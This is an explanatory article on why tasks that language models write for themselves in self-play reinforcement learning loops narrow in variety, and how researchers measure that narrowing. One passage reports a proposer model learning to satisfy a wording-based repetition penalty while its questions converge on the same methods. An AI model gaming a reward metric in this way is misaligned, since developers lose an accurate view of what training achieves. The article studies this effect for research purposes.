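# How the tasks that language models set for themselves lose variety during self-training

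## How a model sets its own tasks, and what it means for them to narrow

Developers often train language models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. People normally supply the problems. Since 2025, several research groups have had the model write the problems too, partly because expert-written ones are slow and costly to produce. Huang, Yu and colleagues give another reason in *R-Zero* (2025), arguing that human-written problems could hold back models that might otherwise surpass people.

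Such training tends to help for a few rounds and then stall. As training proceeds, the problems often narrow toward a few formats, a few topics or one solution method, sometimes while the wording still looks varied. This narrowing is usually called diversity collapse.

### The loop and its three roles

A proposer writes a task, and a solver attempts it several times. A judge then turns the attempts into a reward. The judge can be a program that runs code, a vote among the solver's own answers, or a language model that gives a score. Reinforcement learning updates the proposer and the solver, and the next round begins. The solver is rewarded for getting tasks right. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's results, and it gets little or no reward for a task that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong.

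The idea predates its use in language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split one simulated agent into Alice, who set a task by carrying it out, and Bob, who had to undo or repeat what she did. The two had separate parameters, and Alice's reward grew with how much longer Bob took than she did. They acknowledged in an appendix that maximising expected reward pushes Alice toward the single hardest task for Bob and gives her no reason to cover the range of tasks he finds hard. In a swimming environment, she mostly taught him to move in one direction.

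Language-model versions differ in which roles share weights. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both propose and solve tasks, and changes the prompt to switch roles. A Python interpreter serves as the judge. Each task consists of a program, an input and the program's output, one of which is hidden from the solver. In deduction tasks the solver predicts the output. In abduction tasks it finds an input that would produce a given output, and in induction tasks it reconstructs the program from examples and a short description. The researchers supplied only one example, a function that returns its input.

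From there the model builds a store of its own past tasks. For deduction and abduction, the prompt contains a few of these and an instruction to write something different. The interpreter runs each new program and rejects it if it fails, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) call this kind of filter a data gate because it determines which tasks enter the training pool.

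In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's reward for a task is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The highest reward therefore goes to a task that the solver gets right only once in many attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty.

*R-Zero* starts from two copies of one base model and trains them separately, one as proposer and one as solver. The more recent *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a loop for long tasks in interactive environments, also starts both roles from one base model and trains them in alternating phases. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, instead describe loops in which one base model proposes, solves and judges, so improving any role changes the weights behind all three. *J-Zero* (2026) also has a judge alongside its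 proposer and solver.

Huang and colleagues ran their loop with separate and shared weights on a model with four billion parameters. With separate weights, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose to 49.1 in the third round and fell to 46.5 in the fourth. With shared weights, it peaked at 47.3 in the first round and had dropped to 43.9 by the fourth. They suspect overconfidence, since the model that set the question also votes on its answer. The result may not apply to *Absolute Zero*, where an interpreter supplies the answer and the model's confidence doesn't affect it.

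### One round of R-Zero

Most of the later work on narrowing analyzes the *R-Zero* loop. Its proposer always receives the same instruction, to write a new and challenging competition problem from any field of mathematics, so all the variety in the questions has to come from the model's sampling.

The round opens with the proposer's training, during which the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each proposed question ten times. Its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the loop treats as correct, and the share of the ten answers that match it is the agreement score, s. The uncertainty reward is then

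min(s, 1 − s),

which peaks when half of the answers agree.

Suppose the question is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" and that six of the ten sampled answers are 80, two are 93, one is 106 and one is 79. The pseudo-label is 80, s is 0.6, and the reward is 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. (Huang and colleagues write the reward as 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is twice as large and gives 0.8 here. Both versions rank questions identically, but a repetition penalty of fixed size has twice the relative effect on the smaller one.) The correct answer is 80, but the reward would have been the same if six answers had been 93, because s measures agreement and the calculation doesn't check the arithmetic.

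A repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. It then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group. If the divisibility question belongs to a group of ten in a batch of 100, its reward falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Questions that are mathematically equivalent but worded differently can land in different groups, as *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found in *R-Zero*'s fifth round.

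The update itself uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second model to estimate how good an output ought to be. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Each update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model keep the steps small. *R-Zero*'s proposer samples four questions at a time. If their rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update makes questions like the first more likely and questions like the last less likely. The proposer takes five of these training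 steps per round.

The proposer is then held fixed while the solver's training set is built. It writes 8,000 candidate questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree with the pseudo-label. The divisibility question passes the filter because six of its answers agree. Accounts of the upper limit differ. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Questioning the Questions* both give the range as 0.3 to 0.8, which would also admit a question with eight matching answers.

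Huang and colleagues suggest that the filter also improves question quality, because very low agreement often signals an ambiguous or badly posed question. Later evidence points the other way. *Questioning the Questions* used a stronger model to check samples of 200 questions per round. In the fifth round, 39.5% of questions were valid, meaning well posed with a determinate answer, compared with about 28% of those that had passed the filter. This may be because broken questions also split the solver's answers, and the filter does not distinguish that disagreement from disagreement caused by difficulty.

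The solver then trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions. It produces five answers per question and receives 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. If three of the five match, the mean reward is 0.6, and the advantages are roughly +0.8 for the matching answers and −1.2 for the rest. When the pseudo-label is wrong, these rewards train the solver toward the wrong answer. To estimate how often this happens, Huang and colleagues compared the pseudo-labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed were correct. The labels matched on 79% of first-round questions and 63% of third-round ones. In a separate check against Google's Gemini, the figures were 71% and 49%. The improved solver becomes the fixed opponent in the next round of proposer training.

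Half-agreement is preferred because the solver learns from a question only when its answers earn different rewards. If all of the answers match the pseudo-label, or none does, every advantage in the group is zero. When rewards are 0 or 1, their variance is s(1 − s), where s is the share of answers that match, and it is largest when s is one half. Huang and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work in which this variance sets a lower bound on how far the current solver is from an optimal one, so questions with s near one half should offer the most to learn.

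That argument applies whatever a question is about. If a puzzle reliably splits the solver's answers, a thousand rewordings of it would each earn the full uncertainty reward, and only the repetition penalty would discourage them. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that this problem comes from a difference between language and games. In Go, the rules limit the legal moves, and an opponent cannot stay challenging without playing better. No comparable rule ensures that a question in English is hard for an interesting reason, so a proposer can keep reusing templates that produce errors or disagreement. This hypothesis fits the way the reward works.

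### Four ways for tasks to narrow

Variety matters because the solver practises only on the tasks it is given. If no task in the pool requires a skill, that skill can improve only by transfer from other training, however large the pool is. The task distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which the proposer writes each kind of task at a given point in training, can narrow. "Kind" can mean several things, and a set of tasks can be broad in one sense and narrow in another.

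Narrowing is easiest to spot in the format of the tasks. A proposer might begin nearly every question with "Find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers such that" and vary only the condition that follows. Even if the conditions covered algebra, geometry and number theory, the solver would always be counting something and reporting one whole number. It would never have to read a table or find the flaw in a proof.

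The tasks a model sets itself can narrow in topic while still varying in format. For example, by the fourth round, nine in ten questions might be about remainders after division, but some would be puzzles about which weekday a date falls on, some bare equations, and some requests for a proof.

Narrowing in the required skill is harder to see. A theatre sells 40 tickets, some at £5 and some at £8, and takes £260; how many of each did it sell? A chemist mixes a 10% solution with a 40% solution to get 30 litres at 20%; how much of each is needed? The two questions have different subjects and share few words, but both require solving a pair of linear equations in two unknowns, so a solver that can do one can very likely do the other. Li and colleagues define f as the function that maps a question to the reasoning skills needed to solve it. Many questions map to the same skills, so a set of questions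 q can vary widely in wording while f(q) hardly changes. They argue that variety in f(q) is what matters for training.

A model can also recycle questions from earlier rounds, which shows up only when someone compares rounds. For example, it writes many questions in round one about how many handshakes take place at a party of 20, moves on to the areas of triangles in round two, and returns to handshakes in round three, now with 30 guests. *R-Zero*'s penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so it deducts nothing when an old question comes back in a later batch.

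A remedy for one kind of narrowing may not prevent the others. *Absolute Zero* builds its three task types into the algorithm and proposes tasks of all three types at every step, which guards against losing any of them. But the programs in those tasks could still all become, for instance, small exercises in reversing strings.

### What narrowing is not

A shrinking range of tasks is different from a shrinking range of answers, though the two are easy to confuse. Dineen and colleagues cite work showing that models trained by reinforcement learning produce fewer distinct solutions to a given problem. For example, a solver that once answered a geometry question sometimes with coordinates and sometimes with similar triangles might now use coordinates every time, even if the questions it is given are as varied as ever.

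In *R-Zero* the two can still affect each other, because the proposer's reward depends on disagreement among the solver's final answers. If the solver gives the same answer ten times out of ten, s is 1 and the proposer gets no reward for the question, whatever its topic. So once the solver's answers on some subject become uniform, whether or not they are correct, the proposer no longer gets a reward for asking about it. Diversity collapse is also distinct by definition from model collapse, which is the degradation of models trained generation after generation on their predecessors' output, although Huang and colleagues suspect that something like model collapse contributes to *R-Zero*'s later decline.

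Difficulty is also separate from variety. The loop is meant to make tasks harder as the solver improves, but a change in difficulty does not by itself show whether variety has changed. Huang and colleagues tested the same first-round solver on 200 questions from each of three rounds. It scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, which they read as a steady rise in difficulty. The untrained base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the three sets, so the rise may not have been steady. The scores could be the same whether the third-round questions ranged across all of mathematics or were all longer versions of the ticket problem.

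## How the variety of a set of tasks is measured

Telling those two cases apart requires a measure of variety. Researchers have used at least eight, which differ mainly in how they compare questions: by their wording, by their meaning as a neural network encodes it, by the programs that solve them, or by using a stronger model to classify whether two questions are the same exercise. The same set of questions can look varied on one measure and almost uniform on another.

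### Shared wording

Self-BLEU is the usual measure of repeated wording. It builds on BLEU, the overlap score behind *R-Zero*'s repetition penalty, which counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a text shares with a reference text. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the text's runs of each length that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where b is a penalty that drops below 1 when the text is shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU scores each question against all the others in the set and averages the results, so a high value means repetitive wording.

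Two questions can have similar wording but require different mathematics. "How many positive integers less than 1000 are prime?" and "How many positive integers less than 1000 are palindromes?" share eight of their nine words. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, and their geometric mean gives a BLEU score of 0.86. But counting the primes takes a sieve, while counting the palindromes takes a short argument about digits.

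The opposite error, splitting one type of question into several clusters, matters more for diversity collapse. In the fifth-round *R-Zero* questions that *Questioning the Questions* examined, BLEU clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters, which greatly weakens the repetition penalty. If one type filled a quarter of a batch, the penalty for each of its questions would be 0.25 with a single cluster but about 0.01 with 22 equal clusters.

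BLEU can still detect some lightly reworded duplicates. Li and colleagues give three versions of a question about arranging the letters of MATHEMATICS as an example of duplicates that might pass a BLEU filter. Two of them differ only in their opening words and share their last 14 words, which gives a BLEU score of about 0.69. The threshold for *R-Zero*'s penalty is 0.5 in the settings that Dineen and colleagues list, so those two would probably be grouped in the same cluster. BLEU is much less reliable when the question's whole story changes.

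Both groups of researchers also track the proposer's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next word. Low entropy suggests predictable text. High entropy is weaker evidence of variety, because a proposer can phrase the same task in many ways.

### Distances between embeddings

Researchers compare the meanings of tasks using an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

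The simplest summary is the mean distance over all pairs of n questions:

mean pairwise distance = 1 − (sum of cos(i, j) over all pairs i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)).

The mean distance between questions falls when the whole set bunches together, but it is a poor measure of how the questions are arranged. For example, if unrelated questions are a distance of 1 apart, four questions that form two identical pairs, unrelated to each other, have a mean distance of 2/3. Four different questions that are each 2/3 away from the others have the same mean.

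Li and colleagues also report the spread of a set, which is the average distance from each question's vector to the centre of all the vectors. This adds little to the mean pairwise similarity, which for vectors of length one determines the average squared distance to the centre. The two measures will therefore nearly always move together.

Dineen and colleagues define a round's novelty rate as the share of its questions whose nearest neighbour in any earlier round is more than 0.3 away in cosine distance. Unlike a measure confined to one round, it can detect a proposer's return to old material. However, it ignores repetition within the round, so if a proposer wrote one new question and copied it a thousand times, the novelty rate would be 100%. The rate also tends to fall as earlier questions accumulate, because a new question is more likely to have a close neighbour among them. A cut-off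 of 0.3 is not equally strict for all encoders, since some place unrelated mathematics questions closer together than others do.

Dineen and colleagues add a measure based on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement implies or contradicts another. It counts pairs that contradict each other as more diverse than pairs in which one implies the other. The measure is hard to interpret for mathematics questions, which mostly ask for something instead of making a claim, so it is best treated as a supplement to the others.

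### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, converts the similarities between all pairs of tasks into an effective number of types. A score of 12 means the set is as varied as one with 12 equally common and completely unrelated types.

The calculation starts with a table K that has a row and a column for every question and holds the cosine similarity of each pair. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

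Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Suppose four tasks form two pairs of identical tasks, and the similarity between tasks from different pairs is 0. K then consists of two 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each block has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its number of rows, so the non-zero eigenvalues of K are 2 and 2. Dividing them by four, the number of tasks, gives ½ and ½. The entropy is therefore ln 2, and the score is 2.

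If three of the four tasks are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼. The first contributes 0.216 to the entropy and the second 0.347, for a total of about 0.562, and the exponential of that is 1.75. The effective number is below 2 because one of the two types is much more common than the other.

The score also differs between the two sets that have the same mean distance. The set made up of two pairs of identical questions scores 2, and the set of four different questions, each 2/3 away from the others, scores about 3.5.

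Real encoders rarely give a similarity of zero, so a Vendi score isn't a literal count of the kinds of question in a set. Suppose 100 questions have nothing in common except that they are all mathematics. If an encoder gives every pair a similarity of 0.3, their Vendi score is about 45. If another encoder gives every pair 0.4, the score is about 30. These similarities are realistic, since the averages in Dineen and colleagues' question sets ranged from about 0.31 to 0.36 with one encoder. Scores from different encoders therefore aren't comparable.

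Dineen and colleagues computed the Vendi score with one encoder and mean pairwise distance with another, then repeated the distance comparison with a third. The runs came out in the same order of diversity. This agreement supports the ranking but does not validate any particular effective number.

The score also rises with sample size. If every pair had a similarity of 0.3, 1,000 unrelated questions would score about 230, five times as much as 100 would. The score levels off only once a sample covers most of what the proposer writes. Dineen and colleagues cap each sample at 5,000 questions, but some runs have fewer. In the fifth round, their ordinary run with a four-billion-parameter model had 6,771 questions, while a run with vocabulary dropout, a remedy that blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, had 3,377. If the scores came from those sets, the smaller sample would tend to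 understate the variety of the run with dropout, so the difference in size doesn't explain that run's higher score.

### Coverage of fixed clusters

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measures variety using clusters of problems fixed before training. Mishra embedded about 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and divided them into 128 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. Each generated question belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. Because the clusters stay the same from round to round, researchers can see which ones the proposer has stopped writing questions for.

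The simplest statistic is the number of active clusters, meaning those with at least one question. It counts a cluster with one question the same as a cluster with a hundred. Entropy also reflects how evenly the questions are spread across the clusters. Questions from the untrained base model fell into 89 clusters, but their entropy was 4.96 bits, about the same as if they had been spread evenly over 31 clusters. Mishra also reports the share of questions in the ten fullest clusters and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every cluster holds the same number of questions and approaches 1 when one cluster holds nearly all of them.

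The results depend on how finely the map divides mathematics. Mishra kept the number of clusters at 128. With ten clusters, a proposer could write nothing but polynomial-divisibility problems and still appear to be working broadly in algebra. With several thousand, most clusters would be empty whatever the proposer wrote, because the samples averaged only about 20 questions per cluster even with 128.

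Mishra acknowledges several other limits. The map cannot represent kinds of problem missing from MATH, and the paper tests only one encoder, which could merge distinct kinds of problem. The training reward also uses the same embedding space as the evaluation. A proposer that earns more for reaching rare clusters will probably reach more of them, but that increase is weaker evidence of mathematical variety than a gain on a measure the reward did not use.

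### Programs that solve the questions

Li and colleagues try to measure the variety of skills needed to answer a set of questions. They give each question to a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which writes a Python function that solves it. They instruct the model to leave out the question's story by turning numbers into arguments of the function and replacing names such as "apple" or "speed" with x and y. A second model then embeds each program, and they use the cosine similarity between two programs' embeddings to estimate how similar the skills are.

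Comparing the code that solves each task can reveal when tasks with different settings use the same method. In one example from the prompt, a farm has 35 heads and 94 legs, and the task is to find how many of the animals are rabbits. The function defines two unknowns, writes one equation for the heads and one for the legs, and solves them. The same problem about cars and motorcycles would produce nearly the same code.

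A program is only a stand-in for the reasoning a problem requires. Many problems that ask for "the smallest positive integer n such that" some condition holds can be solved with a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the coding model writes that loop for a problem about repeating decimals and again for one about Euler's totient function, the two programs will look alike, although a person would need different theorems. The coding model can also make similar problems look different by writing a loop for one and a formula for the other. Li and colleagues showed that using the measure as a penalty improved training, but this doesn't establish that problems with similar programs require similar skills. They also warn that the measure may not work for tasks that are hard to express as code. A request for a persuasive letter, for example, has no obvious solver function.

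### Judgement by a stronger model

Another approach is to ask a capable model to sort the questions into groups. In *Questioning the Questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol received 200 questions one at a time, with no indication of which method or round they came from. It either placed each question in an existing group or started a new one. Each group was defined by a short description and its first question, neither of which changed afterwards. Questions belonged together if they had the same distinctive mathematical construction and made the same kind of request. Sharing only a topic or a generic technique was not enough.

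The result is the top-five share, the percentage of questions that fall into the five largest groups. This is easier to interpret than an embedding score because a reader can inspect the groups and dispute them. But the order of the questions can affect the groups, since a group that starts with an unusual question might end up with more or fewer of the later ones. So the researchers shuffled the same 200 questions three times, started from an empty list each time and averaged the shares.

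Shuffling deals with the order but does nothing about the luck of the original draw. For a group that makes up 60% of the pool, the standard error of its share in a sample of 200 is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

so a 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points either way. If two rounds both have shares near 60%, the gap between them would need to be roughly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

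The share held by the largest groups in a sample is also biased upward when the true share is low, because some groups are large partly by chance. If a proposer wrote 200 types of question equally often, any five types would make up 2.5% of its output, but the five largest groups in a sample of 200 questions would typically hold about 10%. The bias is small when a few types dominate, so it matters most for claims that a proposer is very diverse.

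More sampling does not correct errors in the model's own judgement, and *Questioning the Questions* reports no comparison with human groupings. A model that is consistently too strict or too lenient in grouping tasks could still rank two rounds correctly, but the percentages would be off. The percentages also depend on the instructions. When Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check for repeats of earlier questions, their prompt told it to count questions that shared a core technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. GPT-4o saw only the three earlier questions whose programs were most similar to the new one, so its judgements are not fully independent of the program measure. Percentages from the two papers should therefore not be compared directly.

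### Learnable structure

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity in 2026 as a measure of how much reusable structure a learner of limited capacity can extract from data. Researchers use it to check whether tasks that look varied contain anything to learn, although it is not strictly a measure of variety.

The definition, as Liu and colleagues set it out, rests on the idea of the shortest description. A model P of the data X has a length |P|, and the data has a further length once the model has predicted what it can. Among all the models that fit within a parameter budget C and a computation budget T, let P* be the one that minimises

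|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of the best model. The other term, the bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to a learner with that budget.

A single question repeated a thousand times has low epiplexity, because a very short model predicts all of it. A list of random digits also has low epiplexity, because it has no pattern for a model to capture, but its bounded entropy is high. A set of tasks has high epiplexity only if it contains structure that takes many bits to describe and that the learner can find. Which structure the learner can find depends on its compute budget, so a large model might learn the rule behind a sequence that a small model can't distinguish from noise.

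Nobody can search every possible model, so Dineen and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training. They take a fresh copy of the base model, add a small set of adjustable weights and train these on the proposer's questions. In the first pass they record the loss on each batch before the model learns from it. They then train for up to 20 passes and compare:

epiplexity per token ≈ (first-pass loss − final training loss) / ln 2.

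If the average loss falls from 1.6 to 1.1 nats per token, the estimate is about 0.72 bits per token. A big drop means the questions contained a lot that the model could learn.

The observer in this procedure trains on the text of the questions and never solves them, so a proposer that learned a rich new style of storytelling could raise the score without asking for any new mathematics. Memorising individual questions could also lower the final loss, although the researchers stop training when performance on held-out questions stops improving. The observer is always the same base model as in the loop, so estimates for the four-billion and eight-billion-parameter models come from different learners and aren't on a common scale.

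### Three stories with one method

The differences are easier to see on a small set. Add the farm problem to the theatre and chemistry problems from the discussion of skills above:

- A farm has chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs between them. How many rabbits are there?
- A theatre sells 40 tickets, some at £5 and some at £8, and takes £260. How many of each did it sell?
- A chemist mixes a 10% solution with a 40% solution to get 30 litres at 20%. How much of each is needed?

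Each problem gives a total and a weighted total, so the solver writes x + y = N and ax + by = M, then solves for x and y. The answers are 12 rabbits, 20 tickets of each kind, and 20 litres of the weaker solution and 10 litres of the stronger.

The embedding values in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that a text encoder gives each pair of questions a similarity of 0.4 and a code encoder gives each pair of solver programs a similarity of 0.95.

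| Measure | Result for the three problems |
|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0, the most varied result possible, because no two problems share a run of four words |
| Mean pairwise distance, question text | 0.6 |
| Novelty rate | 100% for the second and third problems if each appears in a later round than the one before, since 0.6 exceeds 0.3 |
| Vendi score, question text | About 2.6 out of 3 |
| Vendi score, solver programs | About 1.2 out of 3 |
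| Fixed clusters | One to three clusters, depending on whether the encoder responds more to the algebra or to the setting |
| GPT-4o with Li and colleagues' prompt | Duplicates, if it follows the instruction about shared techniques |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with the prompt from *Questioning the Questions* | One group or three |

The last row is uncertain because the prompt is ambiguous. A grouper might treat "two quantities with a known total and a known weighted total" as a distinctive construction and put all three together, or it might just as well treat simultaneous equations as a generic technique and keep them apart. Teachers could disagree about this too, and the right answer depends on the solver. A model that has just learned to set up two equations may gain from seeing them in an unfamiliar setting, but one that has mastered them probably won't.

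An epiplexity estimate isn't useful for only three questions. For thousands of such questions, it would reflect how much there was to learn about the wording, the numbers and the stories, but it wouldn't isolate the fact that one pair of equations solves them all.

### Single rounds and pooled rounds

Most of these measures can be applied to one round or to all rounds so far, and the results can differ. Suppose the proposer that returned to handshakes after a round of triangles keeps alternating between the two. If the two types are unrelated, its Vendi score is 1 in every round but 1.96 when pooled over five rounds. A proposer that moved to an entirely new type each round would also score 1 every time, but its pooled score would be 5, so only the pooled score distinguishes reusing old types from finding new ones.

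Pooling rounds can hide a late collapse in variety. If four rounds contain the same ten types in equal numbers and a fifth contains only one of them, the score for a single round drops from 10 to 1 in the fifth round, but the pooled score drops only to about 8.8.

Dineen and colleagues report both measures, drawing 2,000 questions from all the rounds so far for the pooled one. Vocabulary dropout produces more variety than the ordinary loop on both. Li and colleagues compare questions across rounds differently, giving equal weight to a new question's highest similarity to any stored earlier question and its average similarity to all of them. The maximum detects direct copies, and the average detects a drift back towards the kinds of question already asked.

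### Invalid tasks

These measures are useful only if the tasks make sense. If someone damages each of a thousand copies of the ticket problem in a different way, such as by leaving out a price, giving contradictory totals, or asking for the number of chairs, the texts and their embeddings become less alike. Self-BLEU then falls and the Vendi score rises, although the solver has gained only broken questions.

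Dineen and colleagues checked whether this could explain their results. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini label which final-round questions in the difficulty range used for training were well-posed, then recomputed the Vendi score on those alone. The run with dropout still scored higher than the ordinary run, by 11.4 effective types for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger. When they kept only the well-posed questions for which the proposer had also supplied a correct answer, the gaps shrank to 7.1 and 2.8.

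The gap of 7.1 is fairly persuasive because the two sets were almost equal in size, at 275 and 269 questions. The gap of 2.8 is not persuasive, because it is between 163 questions from the ordinary run and 325 from the run with dropout, and a larger sample tends to raise the Vendi score by itself. The researchers do not mention drawing samples of equal size, and unless they did, some or all of that gap could come from the number of questions.

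Other measures handle broken questions differently. Li and colleagues tell their coding model to infer the most likely intended problem and write a program for that. Broken copies of one question may then correctly count as similar, but the measure does not detect that they are broken. One of their examples asks for the number of ways to give each of 20 houses "a unique color" from a palette of 10. Read literally, the question has an answer of zero, because there are more houses than colours. Li and colleagues treat it as the standard problem in which neighbouring houses must have different colours. The grouper in *Questioning the Questions* is instead told to classify each question as written. Most of *R-Zero*'s filtered questions were invalid by the fifth round, so the groups at that stage must consist largely of invalid questions.

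The result of a validity check also depends on the model that performs it. In Dineen and colleagues' ordinary four-billion-parameter run, GPT-4.1-mini judged 850 of 946 filtered questions (90%) to be well posed. *Questioning the Questions* reported 28% for the same kind of loop, base model and number of rounds. The runs had different training settings and may have produced different questions, and the two papers worded their criteria differently. But GPT-4.1-mini is also a much weaker judge than GPT-5.6-Sol. If it missed many of the broken questions, the "well-posed" subset still contained some of the variety that the check was meant to remove.

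## What has been observed in training runs

Most of the round-by-round evidence comes from *R-Zero*. Several groups have run it on the same small base models, and all found that its questions became repetitive. They disagree about when this happens and whether the questions become harder or easier. Reports on two other self-training loops describe tasks that grew more varied during training.

### Fewer types of question in R-Zero

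The largest change appears in *Questioning the Questions*, where the researchers ran *R-Zero* on Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In each of the first five rounds, they sampled 200 questions from the solver's training set and had GPT-5.6-Sol group them by type. The five largest types made up 17.0% of the sample in round one and 69.0% in round five, a rise far too large to be chance.

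The first-round figure is what a fairly varied set of questions would give. If about 65 types were equally common, the top five in a sample of 200 would typically make up about 17% of it. By round five, three types made up 59.5% of a sample. Two questions from that round used the same sequence and required the same calculation, but differed in their wording and in how they numbered the terms.

All of these questions had passed the agreement filter, so the figures describe what the solver practised on, and the filter may have caused part of the concentration. If one type of question reliably splits the solver's answers, more questions of that type pass, and they make up a larger share of the training set than of the proposer's output.

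In another run of *R-Zero*, Li and colleagues compared the loop's own repetition penalty with their program-based measure of similarity. The programs that solve the questions became more alike, both within each round and compared with earlier rounds, even though the penalty fell from round to round, which would normally mean more varied questions. The proposer's entropy also stayed low. The proposer was apparently learning to avoid repeating wording across questions, which is all the penalty measures, while its questions called for increasingly similar methods.

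The comparison with earlier rounds is weaker evidence than the rise in similarity within each round, because only the former depends on how many past questions are stored. As with the novelty rate, this store grows every round, so new questions have closer matches even if the proposer's habits never change. GPT-4o's judgements have the same problem because they are based on the closest matches. The share of *R-Zero*'s questions that it labelled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. In Li and colleagues' modified loop, the share fell from 59% to 53% while the store was growing, but that loop penalises close matches, so the fall doesn't show how much of *R-Zero*'s rise came from the larger store.

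Li and colleagues also give examples of recurring templates from their bank of generated questions, but do not state which runs produced them. The questions in one group all begin "Find the smallest positive integer n such that" and then require n, n + 1 and n + 2 to be divisible by three given numbers, respectively. The same procedure solves the version with 3, 4 and 5, where the answer is 3, and the version with 5, 7 and 11, where the answer is 20.

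### An early change, then a plateau

Dineen and colleagues ran *R-Zero* for five rounds on the four-billion- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models, with three random seeds per configuration. Nearly all of the change happened between the first and second rounds, after which the proposer's entropy, the Vendi score and the epiplexity estimate were stable. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the change.

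Two of their measurements are available for every round: the Vendi score of all the questions so far, and the share of questions for which GPT-4.1-mini judged the proposer's answer correct.

| Measure | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, all rounds so far | 4B | 44.6 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Vendi score, all rounds so far | 8B | 40.0 | 41.5 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
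| Stated answers correct | 4B | 75.6% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| Stated answers correct | 8B | 81.4% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 38.0% |

With the larger model, the tasks from all five rounds together were barely more varied than those from the first round alone, so the proposer was adding almost nothing new. A pooled score can hide the loss of task types that the proposer used to write, because it still includes the earlier tasks. The pooled scores are therefore evidence of stagnation, while the top-five share in *Questioning the Questions* is much better evidence of concentration.

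The larger model's questions were also less varied. In the fifth round, it used 1,881 distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) across 7,044 questions, while the smaller model used 2,717 across 6,771. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no sign that a larger proposer avoids the problem.

The plateau after round two does not match Li and colleagues' finding that repetition rose steadily. The results may differ because Dineen and colleagues computed the Vendi score from the text of the questions, while Li and colleagues compared solver programs. A proposer could keep using the same range of stories and vocabulary after round two while relying on fewer and fewer methods. The runs also differed in ways that could have changed the questions themselves.

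### Harder or easier questions

The difficulty of the questions is the strongest sign that these runs took different paths. Huang and colleagues, who built *R-Zero*, reported that its later questions were harder, although their figures for the base model were uneven. Li and colleagues also describe *R-Zero*'s questions as growing more complex, with more conditions and more advanced concepts in each round.

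Dineen and colleagues instead found that the questions became easier for the solver. Between rounds one and two, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger. (They call this share "mean difficulty", but a higher value means an easier question.) In the final round, only 11.8% of the smaller model's questions and 6.4% of the larger model's were between 0.3 and 0.7, the range used to train the solver.

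The proposer is told to write competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. In one fifth-round question from the eight-billion-parameter model, Sarah has five trays that hold 12 cookies each, and the solver must work out how many batches she needs to bake 60 cookies if each batch uses all five trays, which is one. Another question asks how many apple trees a farmer can plant in a field, given the spacing of the rows and the number of trees in each. The researchers chose these examples to match the themes of questions from a modified run, so the examples may not be typical. However, the high agreement scores suggest that easy questions were common.

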